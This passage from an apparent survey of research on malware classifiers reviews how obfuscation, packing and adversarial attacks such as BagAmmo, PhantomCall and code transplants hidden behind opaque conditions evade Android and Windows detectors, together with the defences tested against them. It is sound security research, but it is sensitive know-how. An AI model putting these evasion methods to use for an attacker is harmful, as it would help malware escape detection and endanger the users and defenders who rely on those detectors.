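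The missing figure matters because 99.6% is higher than the accuracy on unmodified apps, and obfuscation shouldn't make classification easier. The published error rates for each family imply about ten mistakes among the 391 malicious test apps. If obfuscation left the graphs unchanged, one of those mistakes was among the 261 apps that the tool could rewrite, and about nine were among the 130 that it couldn't. Dropping 130 apps at random would have removed only three or four mistakes. The apps that the tool couldn't rewrite therefore seem to have been harder to classify, though the error rates and the 99.6% may come from different training runs.

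None of this undermines the argument, but the argument doesn't cover packing, which hides the calls, or inter-procedural transformations, which Errica and colleagues left to future work. They considered inter-procedural transformations harder for an attacker to use, since passing control and data between functions may depend on information that exists only at run time.

### Adding calls to Android apps

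As with instructions, an attacker can add calls more easily than remove them. A new call raises the caller's out-degree and gives the called method a new neighbour. In a layered model, the effect spreads one call further with each layer.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (FCG stands for function call graph). Their attack, BagAmmo, inserts calls that a static tool includes in the graph but the running app never makes. This avoids the difficulty that Errica and colleagues had in mind. The attacker sends modified apps to the detector, receives only a verdict of malicious or benign, and uses the verdicts to choose which calls to add next. The attacker also trains a substitute model on those verdicts to reduce the number of submissions.

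The data came from 21,399 benign and 22,975 malicious apps. Of the 32 target models, 30 combined one of two methods of extracting features from call graphs, MaMaDroid or APIGraph, with one of three levels of detail and one of five kinds of classifier. The other two used a graph neural network, each at a different level of detail. Li and colleagues attacked each model with 100 malicious apps that it had classified correctly. At least 99 of the 100 evaded detection by each model, and the average evasion rate was 99.9%.

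BagAmmo made modest changes, increasing the number of calls in an app by 1.2% to 20.5%, depending on the target, after an average of 7 to 19 rounds of submissions. Against MaMaDroid and APIGraph, it needed the fewest added calls, 7.1% on average, when the graphs were coarsest, with all functions merged into eleven groups. Coarse graphs leave an attacker fewer possible changes to search through, even though they might be expected to hide the attacker's edits.

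Li and colleagues ran 50 modified apps next to the originals and found no difference in behaviour. They confirmed from log messages that the inserted calls never ran. This is the attack's main limit, because calls that never run have no effect on dynamic analysis, as the researchers acknowledge. A static analysis good enough to prove that the calls are dead could also delete them before classification.

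BagAmmo may not succeed against Errica and colleagues' classifier, which was not one of its 32 targets. Some of the calls BagAmmo adds can go to Android functions, and the classifier's extractor would discard those. Added calls between the app's own methods would remain, and the invariance argument doesn't apply to them. How many such calls it would take to change a CGMM verdict is an open question.

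### MalGraph's claim of immunity

Researchers studying Windows malware have also used call graphs for robustness, though they usually discard less. Ling, Wu and colleagues argue in *MalGraph* that a two-level graph makes a detector "immune to adversarial attacks". The upper level is the call graph, including calls to system functions, which the model identifies by name. The lower level is a control-flow graph for each of the program's own functions, with each block described by eleven counts. One graph neural network turns each control-flow graph into a vector, and a second combines these vectors along the calls. The model then takes the maximum of each vector component across all functions.

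At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MalGraph detected 96.45% of the malware in the test set, against 83.53% for EMBER. When Ling and colleagues replaced the control-flow graphs with plain instruction counts for each function, detection fell to 60.28%, which helps explain why designers put the contents of functions back into their models. Doing so gives up the guarantee, because an edit inside a function now changes the features. MalGraph still ignores material outside the code, and Ling and colleagues give the example that appending random bytes to the end of a file does not affect it.

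Ling and colleagues tested robustness with one attack, adapted from a 2020 competition, which changes a Windows file in various ways without altering its behaviour. With up to 50 attempts per file, it evaded MalGraph 9.2% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1% and 24.1% of the time at 0.1%. It evaded EMBER almost every time. MalGraph was clearly harder to evade, but it wasn't immune, and the attack was not designed to target call graphs. The dataset was also favourable, because the researchers had unpacked all packed files and dropped files over two megabytes and programs with very large graphs.

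### Adding functions to Windows programs

*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack on Windows detectors that adds new functions to a malicious program, together with calls to them. Unlike BagAmmo's calls, these run, but the functions don't change what the program does. A defender therefore can't remove them by deleting unreachable code. The attacker can submit files and receives a score for each one.

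The attack used malware from 2025 and targeted MalConv, MalGraph, and SAFE+GNN, a graph neural network that takes the call graph as input and represents each function's instructions as a vector. The table compares the attack with SRL, Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent, and MalGuise, which changes the control-flow graphs of real Windows files. Neither of these earlier attacks changes the call graph. Each cell gives the evasion rate at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%.

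| Attack | Changes the call graph | MalConv | MalGraph | SAFE+GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRL | no | not tested | 51.8% / 30.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| MalGuise | no | 100% / 97.1% | 91.1% / 82.2% | 1.9% / 0.9% |
| PhantomCall, greedy search | yes | 100% / 98.3% | 96.8% / 96.9% | 97.4% / 85.0% |

Against SAFE+GNN, a call-graph classifier, attacks that worked inside functions almost never succeeded, but an attack that changed the graph almost always did. A further experiment showed that this attack depended on adding functions. When it modified the same kind of place in the program but added no functions, its evasion rate fell from 97.4% to 0.9%, and at the looser setting from 85.0% to 0.1%.

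Edits inside functions can affect SAFE+GNN, since it uses their instructions. But it averages over all the functions in a program, so altering a few makes little difference. The averaging also makes it possible to evade detection by adding many functions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 functions with an average score of 0.8. Adding one function with a score of 0.2 barely moves the average, but adding 1,000 of them lowers it to 0.5. In the experiments, adding a few functions at each modified place produced an evasion rate of only 3.8%, and high rates required adding thousands of functions. The typical file grew by 5.0% at the stricter setting and 16.5% at the looser one.

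Against MalGraph, by contrast, the attack's success depended only partly on changing the call graph. Without that change, an otherwise identical attack still succeeded 88.6% and 84.1% of the time, about seven and ten points less than with it, as expected of a model that also depends on the contents of functions. In most cases, modifying a single place was enough. This may be partly because MalGraph keeps maximum values instead of averages, so one unusual function can change them.

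Some of the evasive files no longer worked as malware. *PhantomCall* compares the system calls that original and modified files made in a virtual machine, allowing for normal variation between two runs of the same file. Depending on the target, 86% to 97% of the modified files tested passed this comparison. If those rates hold for all the evasive files, 82% to 91% of the malware that each target originally detected would both evade it and keep its behaviour, which is lower than the headline evasion rates but still a large majority.

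### Attempts to defend the call graph

*PhantomCall* also covers two kinds of defence. The first is adversarial fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on examples of the attack. Training on 300 evasive files and 300 benign ones cut the evasion rate against SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 26.3%. The rate fell much less for the other two classifiers, from 99.9% to 81.0% for MalConv and from 97.1% to 82.7% for MalGraph, though the attacker had to modify two to three times as many places in each file. With only 300 examples of the attack, these results don't establish how much a longer course of training could achieve.

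The second defence uses rules to look for traces of the attack in the file. A rule against executable code outside the usual section caught every altered file, but also flagged 9.5% of 6,867 benign programs. Flagging a file if any of three rules applied raised the false-positive rate to 17.4%, and both rates are too high for a company to use such rules alone.

A narrower rule did much better at first. It checked whether the functions in the unusual section made no calls of their own, and it caught 99.9% of the altered files with only 0.1% false positives. When the attack arranged the added functions differently, the rule's detection rate dropped to 10.5%. *PhantomCall* presents this as an easy way around the rule, but the new arrangement also reduced the evasion rate against SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 50.7% at the looser setting. Against the other targets, the loss was under six points. A defender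 who combined the rule with a call-graph model would at least force the attacker to choose between evading the rule and evading the model.

Another approach is to train the detector to depend less on any particular part of the graph, as *MASKDROID* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) does for Android. Its graph contains the sensitive Android functions an app calls and everything up to two calls away. Training hides the features of 80% of the nodes at random, and the network learns to reconstruct them from the other 20%. The idea is that a model that can do this should cope when an attacker alters part of the graph. The network also learns one reference point for benign apps and one for malware, and it classifies a new app by whichever is closer.

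Zheng and colleagues attacked the detector by adding calls that don't affect an app's behaviour, choosing them with full knowledge of the model. The evasion rate was 32.0%, compared with 41.54% for the best competing detector. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the rate was 19.1%. MsDroid, an older graph-based detector, did better in that test, at 13.2%.

However, evasion rates cover only malware that a detector already catches. MASKDROID caught 87.6% of the unmodified malware and MsDroid only 61.5%. If the evasion rates apply to all the malware each detector caught, MASKDROID would still detect about 71% of all malware after the substitute-model attack and MsDroid about 53%. MASKDROID would detect about 60% after the full-knowledge attack.

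MASKDROID is harder to evade than MaMaDroid, but more of its detections are false alarms. Of the apps that MASKDROID flagged, 29% were benign, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 4%. Only 8% of the apps that MaMaDroid flagged were benign, though its evasion rate in the substitute-model test was far higher, at 69.0%. Zheng and colleagues used only one attack algorithm and didn't design an attack specifically against the masking, so a determined attacker could probably do better than 32.0%. When they trained the detector on apps from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on apps from 2020, it missed 37% of the malware, even though no one had altered the files.

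## How much do ordinary obfuscators and packers hurt detection?

Unlike SRL, BagAmmo and PhantomCall, most obfuscators and packers don't use a classifier's output to choose their changes. On Android, how much they hurt detection depends mostly on which features the classifier uses and how the particular tool works. On Windows, static classifiers often do well on packed files, but partly because they have learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

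### What Android obfuscators change

*Light up that Droid!* (Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues, 2025) applied three open-source obfuscators (DroidChameleon, AAMO and ObfuscAPK) to apps that showed no sign of earlier obfuscation. At least one tool could process 4,749 benign and 4,067 malicious apps. Because both groups went through the same tools, the study could also measure how often classifiers mistake obfuscated benign apps for malware.

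They applied five kinds of change separately. Renaming gives classes, methods and fields meaningless names. Junk code insertion and reordering work as in the table of rewrites above, with some added branches. Call indirection routes calls through intermediate methods. Reflection replaces a direct call with code that looks up a method by name and runs it, so a static tool finds the lookup but may miss the method. Encryption scrambles text and other files inside the app, which decrypts them when needed.

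The researchers measured how much the features changed by dividing the number of features that both versions of an app share by the number that occur in either version. If an app has four text strings and obfuscation replaces one with a new string, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. They also trained a separate random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on each type of feature, using only unobfuscated apps. They measured how much each forest's classifications of the original and obfuscated apps overlapped, where 1 means that no classification changed. The overlaps in the table are averages over all the tools and changes.

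| Feature type | Malware detected, before obfuscation | False-positive rate, before obfuscation | Feature overlap | Verdict overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 86.7% | 15.6% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| App components | 80.8% | 15.7% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Library functions called | 92.8% | 8.1% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Text strings | 90.7% | 8.2% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Pairs of adjacent instructions | 88.4% | 25.2% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
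| Special-purpose features | 76.8% | 14.3% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| File sizes and types | 26.5% | 19.7% | 0.91 | 0.20 |

(For instruction pairs, the published average verdict overlap is 0.83, but the thirteen individual results average 0.78.)

The averages hide large differences between models and types of change. Encryption left almost none of the text strings intact, and the string model's verdict overlap fell to 0.30 with one tool and 0.08 with another. No other type of change altered any of that model's verdicts. Junk code and reordering caused most of the damage to the instruction-pair model, whose verdict overlap fell to between 0.09 and 0.45. Those two changes did not affect the models based on permissions, components, library functions or strings.

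The amount that features change poorly predicts how much the verdicts change. Call indirection cut the overlap in library functions to about 0.49 with two of the tools, yet no verdict changed. It left the original calls in the code and added new methods whose names the trained model had not learned to associate with either class. By contrast, the model using file sizes and types was barely better than guessing to begin with, and small changes were enough to flip its verdicts, even though about nine in ten of these features survived.

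Two tools can also implement the same technique very differently. ObfuscAPK and AAMO check each call before they replace it with reflection, and the library-function model's verdict overlap stayed at 0.95 or higher. DroidChameleon replaces every call whose package matches a prefix on a list, and the overlap fell to 0.31. A study's conclusion about whether library calls survive reflection could therefore depend on which tool it used.

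The results cover only one change at a time and don't include packing. Commercial obfuscators such as DexGuard may hurt detection more. The tools also failed often, especially on malware. ObfuscAPK could process about 85% of the apps on average, but AAMO only 28%. All three tools sometimes rewrite parts of the Android or Java libraries packaged with an app. Molina-Coronado and colleagues warn that this may break the app, so some of the obfuscated malware may not have worked.

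### Detectors meant to resist obfuscation

Molina-Coronado and colleagues then built a detector from permissions, library functions and strings, the three feature types that were both accurate and stable. They trained it, a random forest with 4,683 features, on 2,556 unobfuscated apps. They compared it with DREBIN and with RevealDroid, which Garcia, Hammad and Malek had presented in 2018 as resistant to obfuscation. Each cell gives the share of malware detected and the false-positive rate.

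| Detector | Original apps | Obfuscated apps |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, library functions and strings | 92.0% / 6.5% | 88.9% / 4.4% |
| DREBIN | 91.4% / 10.3% | 87.6% / 8.8% |
| RevealDroid | 85.6% / 11.7% | 83.2% / 12.0% |

None of the changes tested lowered DREBIN's detection by more than four points, even though DREBIN had no special protection. The effect was mild compared with the collapse of Redondo and Ríos Insua's Naive Bayes classifier. DREBIN combines several kinds of feature, including some from the manifest, which most of the changes leave alone.

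The false-positive rate also fell for two of the detectors, so they flagged fewer benign apps as well as fewer malicious ones. Obfuscation probably hid some features that they associated with malware but that benign apps also have. The two test sets don't contain exactly the same mix of apps, so small differences between the columns may have other causes.

The new detector does outperform the others, but the test probably overstates its lead a little. Its training data contained no obfuscated apps, but the researchers chose its feature types for their stability on the same obfuscated apps they later tested it on. Its false-positive rate of 4.4% is also well above what most of the uses described earlier allow.

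RevealDroid is based on the view that permissions and strings are unreliable under obfuscation. It traces the code backwards from each reflective call to find which method the call will run. In DroidSieve, published in 2017, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues took nearly the opposite view. They sorted features by whether obfuscation should in theory affect them and used both kinds, because they found that features that change a lot are often informative.

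RevealDroid's claim of resistance is partly right, since it lost the fewest points of the three. But DREBIN detected more malware after obfuscation, with fewer false alarms, than RevealDroid did on the original apps. The features introduced by detectors that claim resistance were not especially stable either. They make up much of the "special-purpose" row in the first table, which includes the method names that RevealDroid recovers and the certificate data that DroidSieve uses. Extracting these features takes a lot of analysis, which obfuscation complicates. Molina-Coronado and colleagues allowed fifteen minutes per app, so a longer analysis might have recovered more.

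They also criticise how earlier researchers tested such claims. DroidSieve's evaluation covered obfuscated malware but not obfuscated benign apps. The evaluation of CorDroid, a 2023 detector that combines instruction patterns with a graph of sensitive calls, used only one obfuscation tool. Two tools can implement reflection very differently, so a result from one may not hold for another.

### Why lists of system functions hold up

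Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared more detectors under equal conditions in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*. They re-implemented twelve detectors in one framework, trained them on unobfuscated apps, and tested them on 1,303 apps that all four of their obfuscation methods could process. The scores below are F-scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. A perfect detector scores 1.

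| Detector | No obfuscation | Renaming | Encryption | Changed code | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xmal | 0.727 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| RAMDA | 0.635 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| DREBIN | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| HinDroid | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| MalScan | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.461 |
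| MsDroid | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
| McLaughlin and colleagues' detector | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.175 | 0.727 |

The results for Xmal and RAMDA didn't change at all. Both check an app's code for calls to functions on a hand-picked list, most of which belong to Android itself. An obfuscator can rename an app's own methods, but it can't rename the system function that sends a text message, because that function is part of the phone's software. Adding junk code doesn't remove the call either. In the earlier notation, $\Phi(T(z)) = \Phi(z)$ for nearly every app, so the verdict had to stay the same.

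Reflection should be the exception, because it can hide these calls. Liu and colleagues explain that the obfuscation they used was unlikely to affect system functions. A tool that replaces calls as freely as DroidChameleon, which badly disrupted the library-function model in the other study, might give a different result. The stability of Xmal and RAMDA therefore depends partly on the obfuscator.

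Stability is also compatible with mediocre detection. RAMDA's constant 0.635 is below DREBIN's worst score of 0.701.

McLaughlin and colleagues' detector, a neural network that works from an app's code with little human selection of features, fell from a score of 0.750 to 0.175 when the code changed. DeepRefiner, which also works directly from the code, fell from 0.692 to 0.297. MaMaDroid and MsDroid, which depend heavily on program structure, also lost a great deal. But structural features aren't always fragile. According to Liu and colleagues, MaMaDroid, HinDroid and MalScan use the same feature set, yet on changed code MaMaDroid scored 0.150, HinDroid 0.750 and MalScan 0.681. What a model computes from its features can evidently matter as much as which features it uses.

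A tenth of the original test set was malware. If the same share survived the obfuscators, the 1,303 apps behind these scores include only about 130 malicious ones. That is enough to establish the fall from 0.653 to 0.150, but too few to conclude much from DREBIN's three-point change.

### What a packer leaves for a classifier

Packing should be far more damaging than any of these changes, because the original code is no longer readable in the file. Packers differ in how completely they hide that code while the program runs. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes six levels of complexity. At the simplest level, one routine restores the whole program and then jumps to it. The most complex packers restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so the complete program never exists in memory. Many general-purpose unpacking tools fail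 on such files because they rely on the complete program appearing in memory.

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, found no link between packing and accuracy. They collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign files, then trained random forests on static features without unpacking anything. The correlation between the share of packed files in a family and the model's accuracy on that family was 0.015 for detection and 0.0001 for family classification, and neither was statistically significant.

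Dambra and colleagues' explanation is that common packers leave parts of a file untouched, which a classifier can still use. The features that mattered for packed files fit this explanation. In detection, byte sequences made up 62% of total feature importance for packed files and 49% for the others. Instruction sequences made up 8% for packed files and 23% for the others, presumably because the only readable code left in a packed file is the unpacking routine. The byte sequences, which the researchers compare to signatures, can come from headers and data sections. Weak encryption may also scramble the same bytes the same way each time, which gives the model another pattern to match.

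The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Dambra and colleagues identified packing by matching the signatures of known packers, and found it in 22% of the malware, which they call a lower bound. Aghakhani and colleagues also ran their files and looked for code that the program writes to memory and then executes. They classed 33,681 malicious files as packed and only 5,752 as unpacked. When they examined 20 of the files classed as unpacked by hand, 18 were packed. If Dambra and colleagues' signatures missed a similar share, many families they counted as unpacked were actually packed, and the comparison could have missed a real effect. The packing they did find was also mostly mild, since nearly two-thirds of it came from UPX, a packer of the simplest type.

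Detection accuracy on a malware family can also be misleading, because it measures how often the model flags that family's files. A model that flags everything packed would do very well on heavily packed families.

### When "packed" comes to mean "malicious"

Suppose a training set has 1,000 malicious files, of which 750 are packed, and 1,000 benign files, of which 100 are packed. A model that learned only to flag packed files would classify 750 malicious and 900 benign files correctly, an accuracy of 82.5%, while ignoring what the programs do. If a researcher then tested robustness by packing the other 250 malicious files, detection would rise from 75% to 100%, and the model would appear perfectly robust to packing. But on a computer where half the benign programs are packed, it would flag that half as malicious.

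The numbers are invented but plausible. In data from a security company's customers, Aghakhani and colleagues found that about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign files were packed. An earlier study of three million downloads, which they cite, found known packers in 58% of malicious and 54% of benign files. In ordinary use, packing is therefore poor evidence that a file is malicious, even if it predicts malice well in a badly composed dataset.

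To test whether a classifier would learn the rule, the researchers assembled 12,647 packed benign, 4,396 unpacked benign and 33,681 packed malicious programs. They also packed these programs with nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced another 341,444 files whose packer was known. About 95% of these new files still behaved like the originals. The researchers extracted 56,543 static features from each file and again used random forests.

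When the training data contained only unpacked benign and packed malicious files, the model flagged 23.4% of packed benign files as malicious. In another experiment, all the benign training files were packed with one group of packers and all the malicious ones with another. The model then labelled any file from the first group benign and any file from the second malicious, regardless of what the program did. Packers are very easy to recognise, and a model trained to identify them had precision and recall above 99.99% for each one.

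Commercial products seem to have learned the same association. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, packed them with a commercial packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these, 564 were flagged by more than ten products, and 553 (90%) by at least five of the six products that they identified as relying on machine learning and static features.

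This affects research data too. Anderson and Roth counted a file as benign in EMBER only if no product flagged it, and at least 564 of the 613 packed Windows programs would have failed that test. Such a rule tends to keep packed benign files out of the benign class, even when it doesn't label them as malware, so packing looks more suspicious than it is. A looser rule that takes a vote among products could label them as malware.

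Few researchers had checked for this. Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on static classifiers. Ten didn't mention packing or obfuscation, and ten used only unpacked files. Seven reported good results whether or not files were packed, but didn't discuss whether packing was unevenly distributed in their data. The other three studied packed files, but packed their benign examples with only a few packers, which may not have been the ones the malware authors used.

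Adding packed benign files to the training data helps a good deal. When Aghakhani and colleagues increased the proportion of these files, with the packers evenly represented, the model kept both false positives and false negatives relatively low. It could no longer succeed by detecting packing alone, so packed files must contain other information that separates malicious programs from benign ones. That information may be unrelated to harmful behaviour. For example, most of the packers preserved certain headers in a program's resources, which reveal little about what the program does.

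### Certificates instead of behaviour

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) investigated what a classifier uses instead. Each sample contained 8,792 files from the same collection, half of them packed malware. The benign half changed in six steps from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. For each mix, they trained a neural network on five different samples. The tool TRUSTEE then fitted a small decision tree to imitate the network and ranked the features by their importance in that tree. Finally, they identified the top features by looking them up in the files.

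When all the benign files were unpacked, the most important feature in four of the five runs was a four-byte sequence that a common compiler leaves in ordinary code. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Packing had hidden the sequence in the malware, so the network was in effect detecting whether a program was unpacked.

Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, that sequence no longer ranked at the top. Byte patterns from digital certificates largely replaced it, and they stayed dominant even when every file was packed. Software companies often sign their programs with these certificates to prove where the programs come from, and malware authors do so less often. In the mix where 80% of the benign files were packed, one certificate pattern occurred in about 68% of the benign files and 5% of the malicious ones. Calling a file malicious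 whenever that pattern is missing would be right 81% of the time, but it would flag about a third of the benign files.

A valid signature is some evidence of who published a program, but a byte pattern shows only that certificate data is present, not that the signature is valid or that the program is harmless. A classifier that relied on this pattern would also be biased against small developers who don't sign their software.

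Mohammed and Zhang estimate that more than 85% of the features TRUSTEE marked as important had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. The true share may be higher, because they counted short sequences of ordinary instructions, such as a jump followed by a move, as behaviour. Certificates and text fragments again dominated when they repeated the experiments with boosted decision trees, so the problem seems to come more from the data than from the type of model.

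Mohammed and Zhang's test on EMBER is less convincing. In two of three runs, TRUSTEE assigned all the importance to a single feature, a different one each time. They conclude that the classifier depends on one feature at a time. But their classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and a tree that uses a single feature seems unlikely to imitate one faithfully, so the result may well reflect a poor imitation. The same caution applies less strongly to the main experiments, where direct counts of certificate patterns in the files support the explanation.

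### Packers that are missing from the training data

A classifier that relies on the traces particular packers leave should fail on packers absent from its training data. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by leaving out one packer at a time. The false-positive rates for three of the omitted packers were 43.7%, 47.5% and 83.1%. A model trained on files from all their packers missed 42.0% of the malware when tested on packed files as collected. The second result matters more in practice because malware authors often write their own packers or modify existing ones.

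This largely reconciles the two studies. Dambra and colleagues drew their training and test files from the same families, so a packer that appeared in the test had usually appeared in training too. Aghakhani and colleagues also found that static classifiers could work under those conditions. Training on packed files restores accuracy for those packers but may not help with others. Molina-Coronado and colleagues cite a similar result for Android, where a 2018 study found that adding obfuscated apps to the training data easily offset the damage. Their own finding that most obfuscators make the same changes every time suggests why. If a tool always scrambles the same text in the same way, a classifier can learn the scrambled text as a new pattern.

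Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program, and every file it produces has the same static features apart from those of the encrypted data. Even a model trained and tested only on these files couldn't distinguish malicious from benign programs. A model could flag every file from this packer, but it would only be detecting the packer.

Running the program avoids much of this problem, because a packed program has to restore its code to work. Dambra and colleagues trained a model on behaviour recorded during runs of up to five minutes. On familiar malware families, it did worse than the static model (89.2% of malware detected, compared with 95.7%), partly because many files did too little while being observed. On families missing from the training data, the behavioural model detected 89.8% and the static model 81.5%. A model that used both kinds of feature detected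 90.8%.

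## What counts as a realistic evasion attack, and how well do such attacks work?

An evasion attack matters in practice only if it produces a program that still works, and some published attacks, such as SRL, produce only altered graphs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions that a realistic attack has to meet. It distinguishes the feature space, the numerical vectors that a model reads, from the problem space, the real programs. Its attack modifies real Android apps, and every app that the tool could modify without an error evaded DREBIN. Attacks on Windows classifiers have also produced working files, with evasion rates from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

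### From a vector back to a program

The feature mapping $\Phi$ turns a program $z$ into a vector $x = \Phi(z)$. An attacker who knows a model's weights can often find a vector that the model classifies as benign. Finding a working program that maps to that vector is harder, and researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Many programs usually share the same feature vector. DREBIN's vector only lists which features are present, so it doesn't specify which app to build. Other vectors match no possible app. For example, DREBIN infers the permissions an app uses from the calls in its code, so no app can have a vector that marks the permission to send text messages as used without including a call that uses it.

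Attacks on image classifiers rarely run into this problem. The attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the score, and adjust the pixels accordingly. Almost any result is still a valid image. For software, $\Phi$ usually includes steps that have no gradient, such as checking whether a string is present, so the attacker has to search for useful changes in other ways.

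Keeping the program working is also difficult when the classifier reads raw bytes. Park, Khan and Yener (2019), in *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation*, attacked classifiers that treat a file's bytes as the pixels of a grey image and assign the file to a malware family. In one of their examples, adding one to a single byte changes an instruction that copies one register to another so that it copies a register to itself. Nobody would notice the change in the image, but the program no longer does the same thing.

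They first computed an ideal altered image, without regard to whether it would run. They then inserted do-nothing instructions into the original program so that its bytes matched the ideal as closely as possible. The match was never perfect, so they repeated the process if the classifier still gave the right answer. They report misclassification rates of up to 100% with full knowledge of the model and up to 98% without it. One of the networks they attacked was a weak target, since it had classified only 85% of the unmodified test files correctly.

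### Four constraints on the attacker

Pierazzi and colleagues use four constraints to specify what may belong in $\Omega(z)$, the set of changed versions that the attacker can make.

The available transformations are the changes an attacker can make automatically. For instance, an attacker might be able to add code to a finished program but not remove any without breaking it.

A modified program preserves semantics if it still does what the original did. Program equivalence is undecidable, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every test in a given set. A claim of preserved behaviour is therefore only as reliable as the tests used. Attackers can also limit themselves to changes that cannot affect behaviour, which researchers call preserving semantics by construction.

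Plausibility means the result looks like a real program to a person who inspects it. An app that requests every permission Android offers might get past a classifier but still make an analyst suspicious. This constraint is hard to check automatically.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may clean up a program before classifying it, for instance by deleting code that can never run, and the attacker's changes have to survive this. For a transformation $T$ and every cleaning step $A$ that the attacker expects,

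$$A(T(z)) = T(z)$$

Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack by Grosse and colleagues because it only added entries to the manifest, and a defender could find and ignore the permissions that an app never uses. An attack that meets this constraint today may fail once defenders add another cleaning step.

### When an attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for an attack. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes to the vector that the constraints allow, as far as a vector can express them. It might let features appear but not disappear, for example. Suppose that a score below zero means benign. A valid evasive version of the program can exist only if some allowed change to the vector would evade the classifier:

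$$\exists\, \delta \in \Delta : f(x + \delta) < 0$$

To prove this, suppose a valid evasive program exists. The difference between its vector and the original one is a change that $\Delta$ allows, because the constraints on programs are at least as strict as those on vectors. That difference is a $\delta$ that satisfies the condition.

This result lets defenders rule out evasion without searching through programs, because if no allowed change to the vector evades the classifier, no program can either. But $\Delta$ has to cover every change that real transformations can make to the vector. Grosse and colleagues let their attack change at most 20 features. A classifier that withstands all such changes could still fail against a real attacker who changes more than 20.

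The sufficient condition adds a second requirement. For every change in $\Delta$, the attacker must know a valid transformation that produces exactly that change:

$$\forall\, \delta \in \Delta \;\; \exists\, T : \Phi(T(z)) = x + \delta$$

The attacker can then choose any $\delta$ that evades the classifier and apply the matching transformation. The sufficient condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately. It seldom holds for all of a program's features, but it can hold for some, and the attacker can limit the search to those. For example, a program never uses bytes added to the end of its Windows file, so the attacker can choose each one freely. A network that reads raw bytes will process them if they fall within its input limit. An attack can also succeed when the condition fails, since the attacker needs only one transformation that works.

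### Side effects

The sufficient condition usually fails because a change to a program alters more features than the attacker wanted. To add a call, an attacker may also have to add code that prepares its inputs and the libraries that it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting extra changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

$$\Phi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious program scores +1.0 and the classifier labels anything below zero as benign. The attacker finds a feature with a weight of −1.5. Adding it to the feature vector lowers the score to −0.5, which the classifier would label benign. But the code that contains this feature also adds two others, with weights of +0.3 and +0.4. The real program therefore scores $1.0 - 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = +0.2$, and the classifier still detects it.

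The same code could work in another program. DREBIN counts each feature once, so if the malware already had the feature with the weight of +0.4, adding it again would change nothing. The new score would be $1.0 - 1.5 + 0.3 = -0.2$, and the malware would evade detection. Side effects can also have negative weights, which help the attacker. In general, nobody can calculate side effects exactly without making the change to the actual program, so a researcher who tests only feature vectors can't tell how many of the successful attacks would work in real programs.

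### The test on 170,000 Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN with more evenly spread weights. They collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018 and used a random 66% for training and the rest for testing. They split the apps at random to keep the test apps similar to the training apps, so that new kinds of malware would not inflate the attack's success. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM detected only 4,108. They had full knowledge of each classifier's weights and attacked only the malicious apps it had detected.

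The attack transplants code from benign apps into malware. For each feature that DREBIN strongly associates with benign apps, the researchers looked for apps that contained it and cut out the relevant code, along with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs. To estimate what other features each piece would add, they inserted it into an almost empty app and extracted the features. They discarded any piece whose features added up to a malicious score.

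For each malicious app, the attack ranks the remaining pieces by how much each would lower the app's score, given the features the app already has. The attack adds pieces to the plan until the predicted score is low enough, then builds the app and classifies it again to check the prediction.

The design accounts for each of the four constraints. The attack only adds code, which never runs because it sits behind a condition that is always false. A defender's tool might detect such a condition and delete the code, so the researchers based the conditions on 3SAT, as Moser and colleagues had done to disguise jumps. The researchers confirmed that a standard program optimiser didn't remove these conditions. For plausibility, they used code from real apps and allowed each piece to add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. The great majority of the modified apps were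 within the range of benign apps on measures such as size.

Every app that the tool modified without an error evaded both classifiers at both confidence levels tested. At the lower level, the attack stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold, while at the higher level it continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps.

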